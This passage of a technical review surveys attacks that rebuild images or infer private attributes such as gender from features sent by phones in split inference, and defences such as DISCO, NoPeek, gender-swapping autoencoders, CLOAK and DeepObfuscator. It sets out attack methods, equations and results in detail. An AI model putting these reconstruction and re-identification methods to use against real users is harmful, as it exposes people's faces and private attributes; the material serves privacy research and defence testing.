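Qiu and colleagues tested three defences, all at the early split, where the attacker's task is easiest. DISCO, which trains a small module to delete some channels (each the output of one filter), lowered the PSNR only from 33.1 to 31.2. The Siamese defence, which trains the phone's layers to produce features that resist inversion, lowered it to 29.1. NoPeek, which adds a training penalty for features that depend statistically on the input, lowered it the most, to 22.4. They concluded that DISCO was weak, but they had set it to delete just 10% of the channels.

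### DRAG

A generator trained on faces doesn't help an attacker rebuild a photograph of a kitchen. Lei and colleagues avoided this limitation by using Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on a large, varied set of images. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

Their attack, DRAG, steers this process towards the observed features. At each step, the attacker has a noisy picture x_t and the model's guess at the noise in it, ε(x_t). Since the phone's layers give reliable features only for clean pictures, the attacker first estimates the finished picture:

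$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The number α_t, which the noise schedule fixes in advance, is the share of the picture that is signal. For example, if a pixel of x_t is 0.7, the guessed noise is 0.5 and α_t is 0.64, the estimate is (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.5. The attacker runs this estimate through the phone's layers, measures how far its features are from z, and nudges the noisy picture in the direction that would bring them closer. DRAG does this 16 times at each of 250 noise levels. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, so the attack decompresses each estimate first.)

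The main target was the vision half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and computes a list of features, or token, for each. Lei and colleagues attacked the features produced after different numbers of its 12 layers, using ten test images from each of three collections: everyday scenes, faces and ImageNet photographs. The table shows MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales.

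| Split after layer | Search with total variation | GLASS | DRAG | DRAG with a generator trained only on bedrooms | Inverse network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

With a generator trained only on bedroom images, DRAG did just as well up to layer 3, because the early features determine the picture almost completely. At layer 12, the bedroom generator lowered its score from 0.67 to 0.40, since much of the picture had to come from the generator. Thirty images are too few to settle small differences, but this gap is large.

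The inverse network has the highest score in every row, yet its reconstructions from late layers looked worse. Lei and colleagues also computed LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to the original and the reconstruction, and so matches visible likeness better than comparing pixels does. At layer 12 the inverse network scored 0.36 and DRAG 0.19, where lower is better, as expected if the inverse network returns a blurred average. Starting DRAG from the inverse network's output lowered its LPIPS to 0.17 and raised its MS-SSIM to 0.73.

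DRAG also worked on DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabeled images, with a score of 0.76 after the last layer. It scored only 0.52 after the last block of an older convolutional version of CLIP.

Lei and colleagues tested DISCO and NoPeek on CLIP's last layer. Deleting half of the channels with DISCO lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 79.9% to 78.0% and DRAG's score from 0.67 to 0.08. The score recovered to 0.46 once the attack ignored the channels with the smallest values, most of which DISCO had deleted. NoPeek at its strongest setting lowered DRAG's score to 0.45 and CLIP's accuracy by two points. A third defence shuffled the tokens to hide each patch's position from the server. They trained a classifier to restore the order, but it placed only 21% of the tokens correctly, and DRAG's pictures kept only some features of the originals. *Position Matters* used a stronger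 position predictor, which undid the shuffling even at deep layers.

### Inverse networks that generate detail

DRAG needs the weights and about half an hour for each run. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a generative prior to the inverse network. One network translates the features into the compressed format that Stable Diffusion uses, and an adapted version of Stable Diffusion then corrects the result in a single step. The attacker needs only pairs of images and features, and 4,096 pairs were enough.

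The correction hardly changed pixel accuracy. On the last block of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the reconstructions had a PSNR of 20.4 without the correction and 20.3 with it. But a classifier correctly identified the subject in 36.8% of the corrected pictures, compared with 4.4% of the uncorrected ones. With only 128 training pairs, it still identified the subject in 27.7%.

In November 2026, Perera and colleagues presented an attack that first estimates the average image for the observed features and how much the possible images vary around it. It then draws one of the possible images at random and refines it with a generator that uses the features throughout. They tested the attack on five recent networks. On one of these, the classifier ConvNeXt, a single refinement step gave essentially the blurred average, with a PSNR of 21.9 and an LPIPS of 0.42. Twenty steps gave a worse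 PSNR, 20.8, but a far better LPIPS, 0.17. CLIP, which the attack did not use, assigned 81% of the rebuilt images the same class as the originals.

This exchange of pixel accuracy for realism has a limit. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier proof that perfect realism need not lower PSNR by more than 3 decibels, which is a doubling of the MSE. In the example with two pixels, choosing a real picture at random doubled the MSE from 0.25 to 0.5. The paper also proves that a perfectly realistic reconstruction has at least twice the uncertainty that the lost information makes unavoidable, where uncertainty is measured by how widely the errors spread.

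### True detail and invented detail

A generative attack can return a sharp face that belongs to no real person. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" to mean convincing detail that the measurement does not support. In one of their examples, a deblurring method drew part of a pair of glasses on a face that had none. They point out that neither PSNR nor LPIPS directly tests whether such a detail is true, so they asked people to compare the reconstructions with the originals.

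The attacker doesn't have the original input, but can check a reconstruction by running it through the phone's layers and comparing its features with the observed ones. A large mismatch proves that something is wrong, but a wrong reconstruction can also match closely. For example, if the phone sent only the sum of the pixels (0.8, 0.2), the reconstruction (0.2, 0.8) would match perfectly even though its bright pixel is on the wrong side. *HalluGen* (2025) generates errors of this kind, which leave the measurement unchanged, so that researchers can test image-restoration methods on them.

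An attacker can learn more by running an attack that starts from random noise several times on the same features. If glasses appear in nine of 20 reconstructions, the features don't determine whether the person wore them. If glasses appear in all 20, they probably come from the features or from the generator's biases. Swapping the generator, as Lei and colleagues did with bedrooms, helps to separate these two explanations, because a detail that appears with both generators is unlikely to be a bias of one.

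Suppose an attack returns a crisp licence plate. Someone testing a defence has the original images and can check whether the characters come from the features. They can run the attack on hundreds of photographed plates that the generator has never seen and count how many characters it rebuilds correctly, then repeat the test with each plate's features swapped for those of another plate. If both runs get 22% of the characters right, the characters did not come from the features. If the real features give 60% and the swapped ones 22%, the features are leaking the plate, although any single character may still be wrong. An attacker who can submit images can run the same test on their own photographs to learn which kinds of detail to trust.

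The reader or face matcher that checks a reconstruction should be one that the attack did not use. An image adjusted to score well on one network can do so through artefacts, without resembling the person. *DiffMI* (2025), an attack on face recognition, therefore scores its faces with recognition models not used to produce them. Even this can fail, because artefacts that fool one network often fool another. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) studied attacks that reconstruct people from a classifier's training data, and found many images that lacked the person's visual features although a separate evaluation network had accepted them with high confidence. Tests of identity are safer if people also look at the pictures.

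### What each attack needs

The search times come from Lei and colleagues' runs on CLIP's last layer. An attacker who uses an inverse network also has to train it beforehand, and retrain it if the phone's layers or the split point change.

| Attack | Weights of the phone's layers | Queries | Similar data | Time per input | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with total variation | Yes | No | No | About 7 minutes | Deep splits, where smoothness is too weak a prior |
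| Inverse network | No | Yes | Yes | One pass | Deep splits, where it returns a blurred average |
| Search on a shadow model | No, but needs the server's layers | No | Yes, with labels | A full search | When the shadow's features differ from the real ones, as at the later split in 2019 |
| GLASS | Yes | No | Yes, to train the generator | 21 minutes for faces, 97 for varied photographs | Deep splits, and images that the generator can't draw |
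| Qiu and colleagues' GAN attack | Yes; much weaker without them | Only if the weights are missing | Yes, to train the generator | 20,000 rounds of search | Late splits when the generator's training data differ from the targets |
| DRAG | Yes | No | No, uses a public generator | About 33 minutes | Heavy channel deletion, unless the attacker adapts; shuffled tokens, unless the attacker can restore their order |
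| Ren and colleagues' one-step attack | No | Yes | 4,096 pairs or fewer | One pass | The last layers, where most subjects are unrecognisable |
| Perera and colleagues' attack | No | Yes | About 68,000 pairs | About 20 passes | Features that do not keep the layout of the image |

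## What happens when an autoencoder does the obfuscating?

A fitness app needs to know whether its user is walking or climbing stairs, but the motion recordings it uses can also reveal the user's gender, age or weight. Researchers call the activity a public attribute, because the user wants the app to infer it, and call the others private attributes. An autoencoder-based obfuscator runs on the phone, between the sensors and the app. It compresses each stretch of the recording into a short code, changes the code to hide a private attribute, and decodes the result into a new recording. The app receives only this new recording. The attacker is the app's developer or whoever buys the data. Because the attacker wants only the private attribute, a re-identification attack is enough.

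### Why a short code can still reveal the private attribute

Researchers chose autoencoders partly because the decoder produces data in the original format. Yang and Ardakanian (2024), in *PrivDiffuser*, explain that several earlier systems released the compressed code, which existing apps cannot read without substantial changes. The short code also makes the private attribute easier to isolate and edit. Jamshidi, Veisi and colleagues (2023), in *Adjustable Privacy using Autoencoder-based Learning Structure*, compressed a small colour photograph of a face from 12,288 numbers to a code of 1,024. They also expected compression to improve privacy, since it loses some of the data.

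How much privacy an autoencoder provides depends on what information it discards. Developers usually train an autoencoder to rebuild its input with minimal error, so it keeps whatever varies most. Suppose each recording of someone's steps contains two numbers, a force from 2 to 8 and a regularity from 0.4 to 0.6. If the code has room for only one number, dropping the force can cause an error of 3, while dropping the regularity can cause an error of only 0.1, so the trained autoencoder keeps the force. If the men in the data step harder than the women, the code also keeps information about gender.

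Jamshidi and colleagues trained an autoencoder on photographs of faces. A gender classifier did poorly on the reconstructed photographs after 13 rounds of training, but did well after 183 rounds, when the reconstruction error was much lower. Compressing the faces twelvefold, with no further protection, lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than ten percentage points from its original 97.3%.

Compression can hide an attribute that accounts for little of the variation in the features. Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning*, split a network that detects lipstick in photographs and tried to stop the server from detecting hats. Their baseline kept only the few directions in which the features varied most. After the network's twelfth block, keeping five directions let the server detect lipstick as well as before, while the attacker's hat detector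 did no better than guessing. Lipstick presumably accounted for most of the variation by that point. After the eighth block, the same method gave little or no protection.

Another option is to stop training the autoencoder to reproduce its input. In *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compress a picture to 512 numbers and decode it into a new picture, training both halves only so that one chosen classifier still labels it correctly. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the chosen classifier reached up to 72.23% accuracy, while other classifiers fell below 2%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. But the altered picture must still contain information about the class for the chosen classifier to label it, so an attacker who obtains that classifier can recover the class too. An attacker who trains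 a new classifier on altered pictures might also succeed, a case Guo and colleagues left to future work.

### Shifting the code from one group to the other

*Anonymizing Sensor Data on the Edge* (Hajihassani, Ardakanian and Khazaei, 2020) tested such an attacker. Its obfuscator changes the private attribute in the code, so that a woman's recording looks like a man's and vice versa.

They used a variational autoencoder, which encodes each recording as a small cloud of possible codes and draws one of them at random. Training penalises clouds that stray far from a standard Gaussian distribution, using a measure called the KL divergence. This helps shifted codes to decode into realistic recordings, because the codes lie close together. They also added a small classifier that reads the gender from the code, so training minimises three terms:

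$$\text{loss}=\text{rebuilding error}+\beta\cdot\text{KL divergence}+\alpha\cdot\text{gender classification error}$$

The weights α and β were both 2 in the main experiment. The last term makes the codes of men and women easier to tell apart, so that shifting a code from one group to the other changes the apparent gender. Training a separate autoencoder for each activity reduced the total number of weights from about 24 million to 2 million.

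The obfuscator handles each window of 2.56 seconds in six steps:

1. Two classifiers guess the activity and the gender from the original window.
2. The encoder for that activity turns the window into a code z.
3. A rule picks the gender that the released window should show.
4. The phone looks up the average code for each gender during that activity. A central server has calculated these averages from training data and sent them to every phone.
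5. The phone subtracts the average of the person's own group and adds the average of the other: z' = z − mean(own group) + mean(other group).
6. The decoder turns z' into a new window of sensor readings.

For example, suppose that codes have two numbers, and that the average while walking is (1, 4) for women and (3, 1) for men. A woman's window has the code (1.2, 4.5). The shift gives

$$z'=(1.2,\,4.5)-(1,\,4)+(3,\,1)=(3.2,\,1.5)$$

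The new code differs from the men's average by (0.2, 0.5), just as her original code differed from the women's average. The shift changes the group and keeps everything that distinguishes this window from a typical one. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer, the whole procedure took at most 5.6 milliseconds per window, while a new window arrived only every 200 milliseconds.

### The fixed swap fails against a retrained attacker

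The main test used MotionSense, a collection of phone recordings of 14 men and 10 women walking, jogging and going up and down stairs. Hajihassani and colleagues first applied the swap to every window. The gender classifier, trained on the original recordings, fell from 93.35% to 17.84%. The activity classifier lost about one percentage point overall, but fell from 95.6% to 89.7% on walking downstairs.

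A score of 17.84% on a gender classification task with two possible answers is a warning sign, because guessing would give about 50%. The classifier still detects gender but outputs the opposite label. An attacker who knows about the swap can reverse every answer and be right about 82% of the time without any training.

Hajihassani and colleagues then ran a re-identification attack. The attacker had 20% of the obfuscated training data, labeled with people's true genders, and trained a classifier of the same design to predict gender from the obfuscated data. Its accuracy averaged 98.8% over 20 runs, higher than the 93.35% on the original recordings, perhaps because the gender term in the loss had made men and women easier to tell apart.

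The attack works because a fixed swap is a one-to-one relabelling of gender, so it removes no information about gender. If every woman's window comes out looking like a man's and every man's like a woman's, then a window that looks like a man's belongs to a woman. The attacker learns this reversal from labelled examples.

The same reasoning applies to more than two groups. In a second collection, MobiAct, 37 people were divided into three weight groups, and each group's windows were moved to the next: light to medium, medium to heavy, and heavy to light. The weight classifier's accuracy fell from 91.64% to 30.37%. Although this is close to the 33% expected from guessing, a perfect rotation would give 0%, because every answer would be wrong. An attacker who knows the rotation only has to shift each answer back by one group.

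The attack also worked on the Anonymizing Autoencoder, an earlier design that trains the autoencoder against one particular gender classifier, so it may learn to fool only that classifier. Retrained attackers reached 93.7%.

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a defence against attacks that use measurements of a chip's power use. The defence alters those measurements by a fixed, public rule. At its strongest setting, retraining one attacker on altered data raised the attacker's accuracy from 45.5% to 56.5%. The paper concludes that a fixed public rule is obfuscation, not a robust defence, and that using a fresh secret pattern each time is more likely to resist attack.

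### Tossing a coin for each window

Hajihassani and colleagues made the swap unpredictable in the same way. For each window, the phone uses a cryptographically secure random number generator to toss a secret virtual coin, and swaps the gender only on heads. The same attack then averaged 77.2%.

An ideal swap would make half of the women's windows look like women's and half like men's, and do the same to the men's. The attacker would then learn nothing about gender from a window, however much labelled data they had. If men and women were equally common, the attacker would be right 50% of the time. In MotionSense, where 14 of the 24 people are men, always answering "man" would be right about 58% of the time if everyone contributed the same amount of data. An attacker with 77.2% accuracy is well above both figures.

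A developer who tested only with the classifier trained on original recordings would have missed most of this leak. That classifier was right on 93.35% of unswapped windows and 17.84% of swapped ones, so it would score about 56% on an even mixture, and the developer would conclude that random swapping had almost solved the problem.

One reason for the remaining leak may be that the shift changes a group's average but not its spread. Suppose the code is a single number, with women's codes spread evenly between 0 and 4 and men's between 5 and 7. The averages are 2 and 6, so the swap adds 4 to a woman's code and subtracts 4 from a man's. Depending on the coin flip, women's codes come out between 0 and 4 or between 4 and 8, and men's between 5 and 7 or between 1 and 3. A released code of 0.5 or 7.8 can therefore only be a woman's. An attacker who answers "woman" for every code more than 1 away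 from both averages, and "man" for the rest, is right about all the men and half of the women, or 75% overall.

The classifier may also be recognising individual people. The test recordings came from later sessions with the same 24 people, so if someone's way of walking survives the swap, the classifier could identify them and output the gender it learned for them during training.

### What an attacker gains from many windows

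Hajihassani and colleagues scored the attacker one window at a time, but a person who wears a fitness tracker sends thousands of windows. An attacker can classify each one and take the majority answer. As an illustration, suppose that the attacker is right on each window with probability 0.772 and that the errors are independent. The majority of 11 windows is right when at least six of them are:

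$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.772^{k}\,0.228^{11-k}\approx 0.98$$

Three windows would already give about 87%.

Real errors are not independent, so this calculation does not measure how well the attack works. Each window starts only 10 readings after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 118 of their 128 readings. Eleven windows without overlap would take about 28 seconds of walking. Even then, some errors would depend on the person. If the attacker mistakes a particular woman for a man in every window, voting does not correct the mistake. In the extreme case, if the attacker is always right about 77.2% of people and always wrong about the rest, 11 windows are no better than one.

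Voting works best against errors caused by the coin, because the phone tosses it again each time. An attacker who understands the leak can do better than a vote. In the example with spread-out codes, one code outside the men's range proves that the person is a woman. A woman has a 1 in 2,048 chance of producing no such code in 11 independent windows.

If the swap were ideal, combining guesses from more windows would not help an attacker, since a majority vote of eleven 50% guesses is right only 50% of the time. More windows therefore only worsen an existing leak, so a small leak per window matters much more for a fitness tracker, which sends many windows, than for an app that sends a single photograph.

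### Noise on everything except the smile

Jamshidi and colleagues divide the code instead of shifting it. Their example is a service that needs to know whether the person in a photograph is smiling. One network condenses the code to two numbers that represent the smile, and another turns it into 1,022 numbers that represent everything else. The obfuscator replaces the first two with the correct answer, adds random noise to the other 1,022, and decodes them all into a new face. The user does not have to name a private attribute in advance, because the noise covers everything but the smile. The user can also adjust the amount of noise without retraining.

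In one experiment, two attackers tried to infer a person's gender from an obfuscated photograph. The weak attacker trained a classifier on ordinary photographs and applied it to the obfuscated ones. The strong attacker had access to the obfuscator, ran similar photographs through it, and trained a classifier on the results. Gender classification was 97.30% accurate on the original photographs. On the obfuscated ones, the weak attacker was 53.55% accurate and the strong one 63.24%. A smile classifier trained on obfuscated faces was 85.43% accurate on ordinary faces, compared with 91.92% for one trained on ordinary faces.

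As the noise increased, the weak attacker's accuracy levelled off at about 50% and the strong attacker's at about 60%. The 60% may not be a leak, because roughly six in ten photographs in the CelebA dataset show women, and an attacker who had learned only this could reach the same score by always answering "woman". The smile, which the obfuscator keeps on purpose, may also be a clue if women smile more often in the photographs.

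### Training an autoencoder on edited pictures

Higgins and colleagues apply their autoencoder to the features that a phone sends in split inference. It changes neither half of the original network, so a company can add it to a system already in use. To make the training data, they used class activation maps, which are heat maps of the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier's answer. In each training photograph, they blurred or blacked out the regions that mattered to a hat detector but not to the lipstick detector. They did not edit regions that mattered to both detectors, so as to protect the server's accuracy. They then trained the autoencoder to turn the features of the original photograph into those of the edited one.

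The results varied widely. In the best case, with ResNet50 split after its eighth block, the attacker's hat detector fell from 73% to 50%, while the server's lipstick detector went from 84% to 85%. With VGG16 and blurring instead of blacking out, the attacker fell only from 90% to 89%. A version for unknown private attributes, which hides everything the lipstick detector ignores, often reduced both the server and the attacker to guessing. The ResNet50 tests used only 200 photographs, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

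Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a strong attacker can always retrain on the protected features, using any modern network. Their design keeps the server's weights fixed, so the server cannot retrain in response. A fall to 50% for one hat detector therefore does not show what a better attacker would achieve.

They also tested reconstruction, using the search He and colleagues introduced in 2019. On a single photograph and VGG16's fourth convolutional layer, the autoencoder lowered the MS-SSIM similarity score from 0.80 to 0.18, well below the 0.35 they counted as success. The search failed on ResNet50 even without protection, so they left that network out of the test. More recent attacks rebuild recognisable pictures from networks of that family, so the 2019 search is a lenient test. An adaptive attacker would also include the autoencoder in the search.

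### CLOAK

*CLOAK* (Yang and Ardakanian, 2025) generates a new code from random noise instead of editing the old one. It uses a latent diffusion model, which works on compressed data as Stable Diffusion does. For motion data, a variational autoencoder compresses each window into a code of 60 numbers. The diffusion model produces a new code in 50 steps, and the decoder turns it into a new window.

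Two kinds of guidance steer the process. The first comes from an encoder that summarises the original window. Yang and Ardakanian train it with contrastive learning, so that windows with the same activity get similar summaries and windows with different activities get different ones. Two people walking should get similar summaries whatever their gender, which encourages the encoder to ignore gender. The second comes from a classifier that estimates gender from the code, and it pushes the new code away from the user's actual gender.

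At each step, the model's guess at the noise becomes

$$\hat\epsilon=(1+w_U)\,\epsilon(z_t,a)-w_U\,\epsilon(z_t)+w_S\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla\log p(s\mid a,\hat z_0)$$

Here z_t is the noisy code, a is the activity summary and s is the true gender. ẑ₀ (the estimate of the finished code) and α_t play the same roles as in DRAG. The first two terms exaggerate the effect of the summary. For example, with w_U = 4.5, a number in the guess that is 0.3 with the summary and 0.2 without it becomes 5.5 × 0.3 − 4.5 × 0.2 = 0.75. The last term pushes away from the true gender, with a strength set by w_S.

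This design gives private information far fewer ways to reach the output. The original window affects the new one only through the activity summary and the true gender in the last term. Quirks of gait that the summary omits cannot reappear, because the model fills in such details at random. But if the last term's weight, w_S, were too large, every woman's window would come out as a man's and the system would become a fixed swap again. On MotionSense, w_S was only 0.008. Leakage was also measured as the distance from 50% in either direction, so a score of 18% would count as a leak of 32 points.

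In the main comparison, the attacker used a classifier trained on original recordings. Its accuracy on CLOAK's output was within 0.02 points of 50%, while the activity classifier scored 97.20%, compared with 97.47% on the original recordings. For PrivDiffuser, an earlier diffusion system from the same group, the attacker's accuracy was 0.04 points from 50% and the activity score was 96.32%. For ObscureNet, a variational autoencoder with random swaps, the attacker's accuracy was 3.46 points from 50%. This comparison can't rank the systems by how much they leak to a retrained attacker, because the coin-tossing obfuscator from 2020 would also keep the accuracy of a classifier trained on original recordings close to 50%.

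Yang and Ardakanian therefore also ran a re-identification attack on CLOAK, again with MotionSense. This attacker had obfuscated windows and true genders for the whole training set, while the 2020 attacker had them for only a fifth of it. A convolutional network reached 54.00% and a larger transformer 57.00%, although both types exceeded 93% when trained and tested on original recordings. The convolutional network scored only 54.42% even on its own training data, so it had learned almost nothing.

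The table compares the obfuscators whose developers reported both kinds of test. All figures are percentages of gender predictions that were correct. The 56 for the random swap is the estimate calculated above.

| Obfuscator | Data | Classifier trained on original data | Attacker trained on obfuscated data | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed swap | Motion | 17.8 | 98.8 | About 58 |
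| Random swap | Motion | About 56 | 77.2 | About 58 |
| Noise on the code | Faces | 53.6 | 63.2 | About 60 |
| CLOAK | Motion | 50.0 | 54.0 and 57.0 | About 58 |

Tests of other systems have found similar gaps. *PrivateHub* (2026), which generates artificial sensor data for smart homes, compares its results with those of an older generator, TimeGAN. On one dataset, attackers identified private activities in TimeGAN's data with 45% accuracy before retraining and 56% after. The paper attributes the rise to the fact that TimeGAN changed mostly the surface of the data.

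CLOAK's attackers did no better than always guessing "man", so their 57% accuracy may reflect the proportion of men in the data rather than a leak. Scoring whole recordings would help show which. If the 57% came from a real signal with independent errors, a majority vote over 101 windows would be right about 92% of the time. If the classifier mostly answered "man" regardless of the input, the vote would stay at about 58% however many windows it used.

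Uneven groups also distort results for other attributes. In a test on recordings of spoken digits, a classifier's accuracy on the speaker's accent, which CLOAK was not set to hide, remained 47 points above chance. Yang and Ardakanian found that the classifier was assigning most speakers the most common accent. Its F1 score, which penalises this, was only 5.82%.

CLOAK worked less well when the public and private attributes were closely linked. In a test on photographs, the public attribute was the person's identity, and the private attribute was their gender or age group. With gender as the private attribute, identification accuracy stayed at 96.61% and the gender classifier fell to chance. With age, identification accuracy dropped to 84.22%, and the age classifier remained about 20 points above chance. Even the gender result offers limited protection, because an attacker who can identify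 the person usually knows or can look up their gender.

For its extra protection, CLOAK also needs more computing power than the 2020 method. On an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer with a graphics processor, it took about 204 milliseconds per window, slightly more than the 200 milliseconds between windows. Yang and Ardakanian offer no formal privacy guarantee, and they ran the re-identification attack on only one of their five datasets.

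## Why do obfuscators that pass their developers' tests fail against new attackers?

A fixed rule such as the gender swap fails because a retrained attacker can learn it. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this by training the obfuscator against a simulated attacker that adapts to it. Obfuscators trained this way have scored well in their developers' tests, but new attackers have recovered much of the information that some of them were supposed to hide.

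### The gap in adversarial training

Let E stand for the layers on the phone, including the obfuscator, C for the server's layers, and A for the simulated attacker. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, a 2022 study of defences for split inference, write the training goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{E,\,C}\;\Bigl[\,L_{\text{task}}(E,C)+\lambda\,\max_{A}\,R(A,E)\Bigr]$$

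L_task is the error on the intended task, R(A,E) measures how well the attacker rebuilds the input from the features, and λ sets the weight of privacy relative to accuracy. The inner step looks for the strongest attacker against the current obfuscator. The outer step changes the phone's and the server's layers so that even this attacker rebuilds the input poorly, while the network still performs its task.

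If the inner step really found the strongest attacker, the result would hold against everyone else too. But no developer can search through all possible attackers. In practice the developer picks one network of a fixed design and trains it for a limited time. Whatever this simulated attacker achieves is only a lower bound on the leak:

$$R(A_{\text{sim}},E)\;\le\;\max_{A}\,R(A,E)$$

Training an obfuscator against one attacker reduces what that attacker can recover, but doesn't necessarily reduce what the best possible attacker could recover. The obfuscator can do this by removing information, but also by storing it in a form that this particular attacker can't read.

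Suppose the released feature is a single number between 0 and 20, and half the users are women. The obfuscator gives women the numbers from 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and so on up to 18 to 19, and gives men the rest. A simulated attacker that can only choose one cutoff and call everyone above it a man is right at most 55% of the time, so training appears to have almost succeeded. But an attacker that checks whether the whole part of the number is odd or even is right every time. In practice, simulated attackers are far more flexible than a single cutoff, but the obfuscator is also a neural network and can produce far more intricate patterns than this one.

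The simulated attacker is also at a disadvantage because it must keep adapting to an obfuscator that changes throughout training. The released obfuscator stays fixed, so a real attacker can train against it for as long as they like.

### DeepObfuscator

*DeepObfuscator* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes an early and influential kind of adversarial obfuscator for phones. In its main example, a service detects whether the person in a photograph is smiling, without learning the person's gender or appearance. The phone runs the first four convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier. Li and colleagues trained these layers against two simulated attackers, a reconstructor that redraws the photograph and a classifier that guesses the person's gender.

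The training repeats a cycle of four batches of photographs:

1. The obfuscator trains against the reconstructor.
2. The obfuscator trains against the gender classifier.
3. Both attackers train on the obfuscator's current output.
4. The smile classifier trains, to recover any lost accuracy.

The obfuscator therefore gets two updates for every one that an attacker gets. In the first batch, it minimises the smile classifier's error plus a penalty:

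$$L_{\text{smile}}+\lambda\,\bigl[S(x,\hat x)-S(n,\hat x)\bigr]$$

Here S is the MS-SSIM similarity score, x is the photograph, x̂ is the reconstruction and n is an image of random noise. The penalty pushes the reconstruction away from the photograph and towards noise.

Li and colleagues had to train against both a reconstructor and a gender classifier because protection against one didn't carry over to the other. When they trained only against the reconstructor, the reconstructed faces lost almost every recognisable detail, but a classifier could still detect gender with 93.7% accuracy. When they trained against both, the MS-SSIM of the reconstructions fell from 0.9458 to 0.3175, and gender detection fell from 97.36% to 58.85%, about what always answering "woman" would score on CelebA. Accuracy on the intended tasks fell by about two percentage points.

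They had trained the obfuscator against an attacker whose layers mirror the obfuscator's, which they assumed made it the strongest design. They then trained three new reconstructors on the finished obfuscator's output. Two followed the U-Net design, which is common for turning one image into another, and one followed ResNet. All four attackers scored between 0.3095 and 0.3175. Finally, they asked 40 people to match ten reconstructions to the right person among four photographs. The participants were right 28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

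This was a careful test by the standards of 2019, but the four reconstructors could have agreed closely either because the features no longer contained the face or because all four failed in the same way. The other score that Li and colleagues reported, a PSNR of 6.32 decibels, suggests that the attackers were weak. It corresponds to an MSE of about 0.233, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. A flat mid-grey picture has an MSE of at most 0.25, which it reaches only if every pixel of the original is pure black or pure white. The attacker therefore scored close to the worst that a flat grey picture could. This may be partly because Li and colleagues trained it on MS-SSIM, which gives little weight to overall brightness. But an attacker that does no better than a blind guess can't show that the face is gone from the features.

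### Sensitive Feature Distillation

Yang and colleagues built an attack that first cleans the protected features and then inverts them. They call it Sensitive Feature Distillation. The attacker doesn't know the weights of the phone's layers but can submit images to them, and has images of the same kind as the targets. The attack has four steps:

1. Train a shadow model, a classifier for the same task, on the attacker's own images and without any defence. Its early layers produce clean features.
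2. Run each of the attacker's images through both the protected phone layers and the shadow model. This gives a pair, the protected features z and the clean features z_s of the same image.
3. Train a network M, the distiller, to turn the protected features into the clean ones, by minimising the squared distance ‖M(z) − z_s‖².
4. Train an inverse network G on the distiller's output, by minimising the pixel error ‖G(M(z)) − x‖². The attacker alternates between steps 3 and 4, so that the two networks adapt to each other.

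To attack a user, the attacker feeds the observed features through both networks and gets G(M(z)).

The distiller makes the remaining information about the input easier to learn, but it cannot add any, because of the data processing inequality. An ordinary inverse network is trained only on the error in the reconstructed image, while the distiller is also trained to match the clean value of every feature. Some of the gain may also come from the attack having more layers.

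Yang and colleagues adapted the idea of undoing a defence with a second model from Song and Shmatikov's 2019 paper *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. That paper used an auxiliary model's features to "de-censor" protected features and then infer private attributes from them. Yang and colleagues extended this from attributes to whole pictures.

They tested three defences on a ResNet-50 trained to classify gender in CelebA photographs. The first was adversarial training, the second added Laplace noise with a scale of 10, and the third, dropout, set 90% of the features to zero at random. For noise and dropout, they trained the network with the defence switched on, which preserves more of its accuracy. The attacker had about 81,000 faces. After the second block of convolutional layers, distillation cut the reconstruction error (MSE) from 0.124 to 0.032 under adversarial training, from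 0.172 to 0.090 under noise and from 0.088 to 0.052 under dropout. Without any defence, the ordinary inverse network reached 0.010.

The next table gives the SSIM scores. Each arrow goes from the ordinary inverse network to the attack with distillation.

| Split after | No defence | Adversarial training | Noise | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional block | 0.785 | 0.370 → 0.618 | 0.289 → 0.500 | 0.416 → 0.591 |
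| Third convolutional block | 0.698 | 0.331 → 0.452 | 0.332 → 0.415 | 0.370 → 0.460 |
| Fourth convolutional block | 0.625 | 0.369 → 0.417 | 0.364 → 0.398 | 0.375 → 0.402 |
| Average pooling | 0.551 | 0.405 → 0.420 | 0.372 → 0.387 | 0.371 → 0.396 |
| First fully connected layer | 0.452 | 0.399 → 0.397 | 0.376 → 0.386 | 0.382 → 0.389 |

At the deepest layers, the ordinary attack scores between 0.37 and 0.41 whatever the defence, which is probably the score for a generic face when the attacker has learned nothing about the person. If so, the attack also produced only a generic face when it scored 0.370 under adversarial training at the second block, and a developer who stopped there would have concluded that the features held no information about the person. Distillation then closed about 60% of the gap between the generic-face score and the undefended score.

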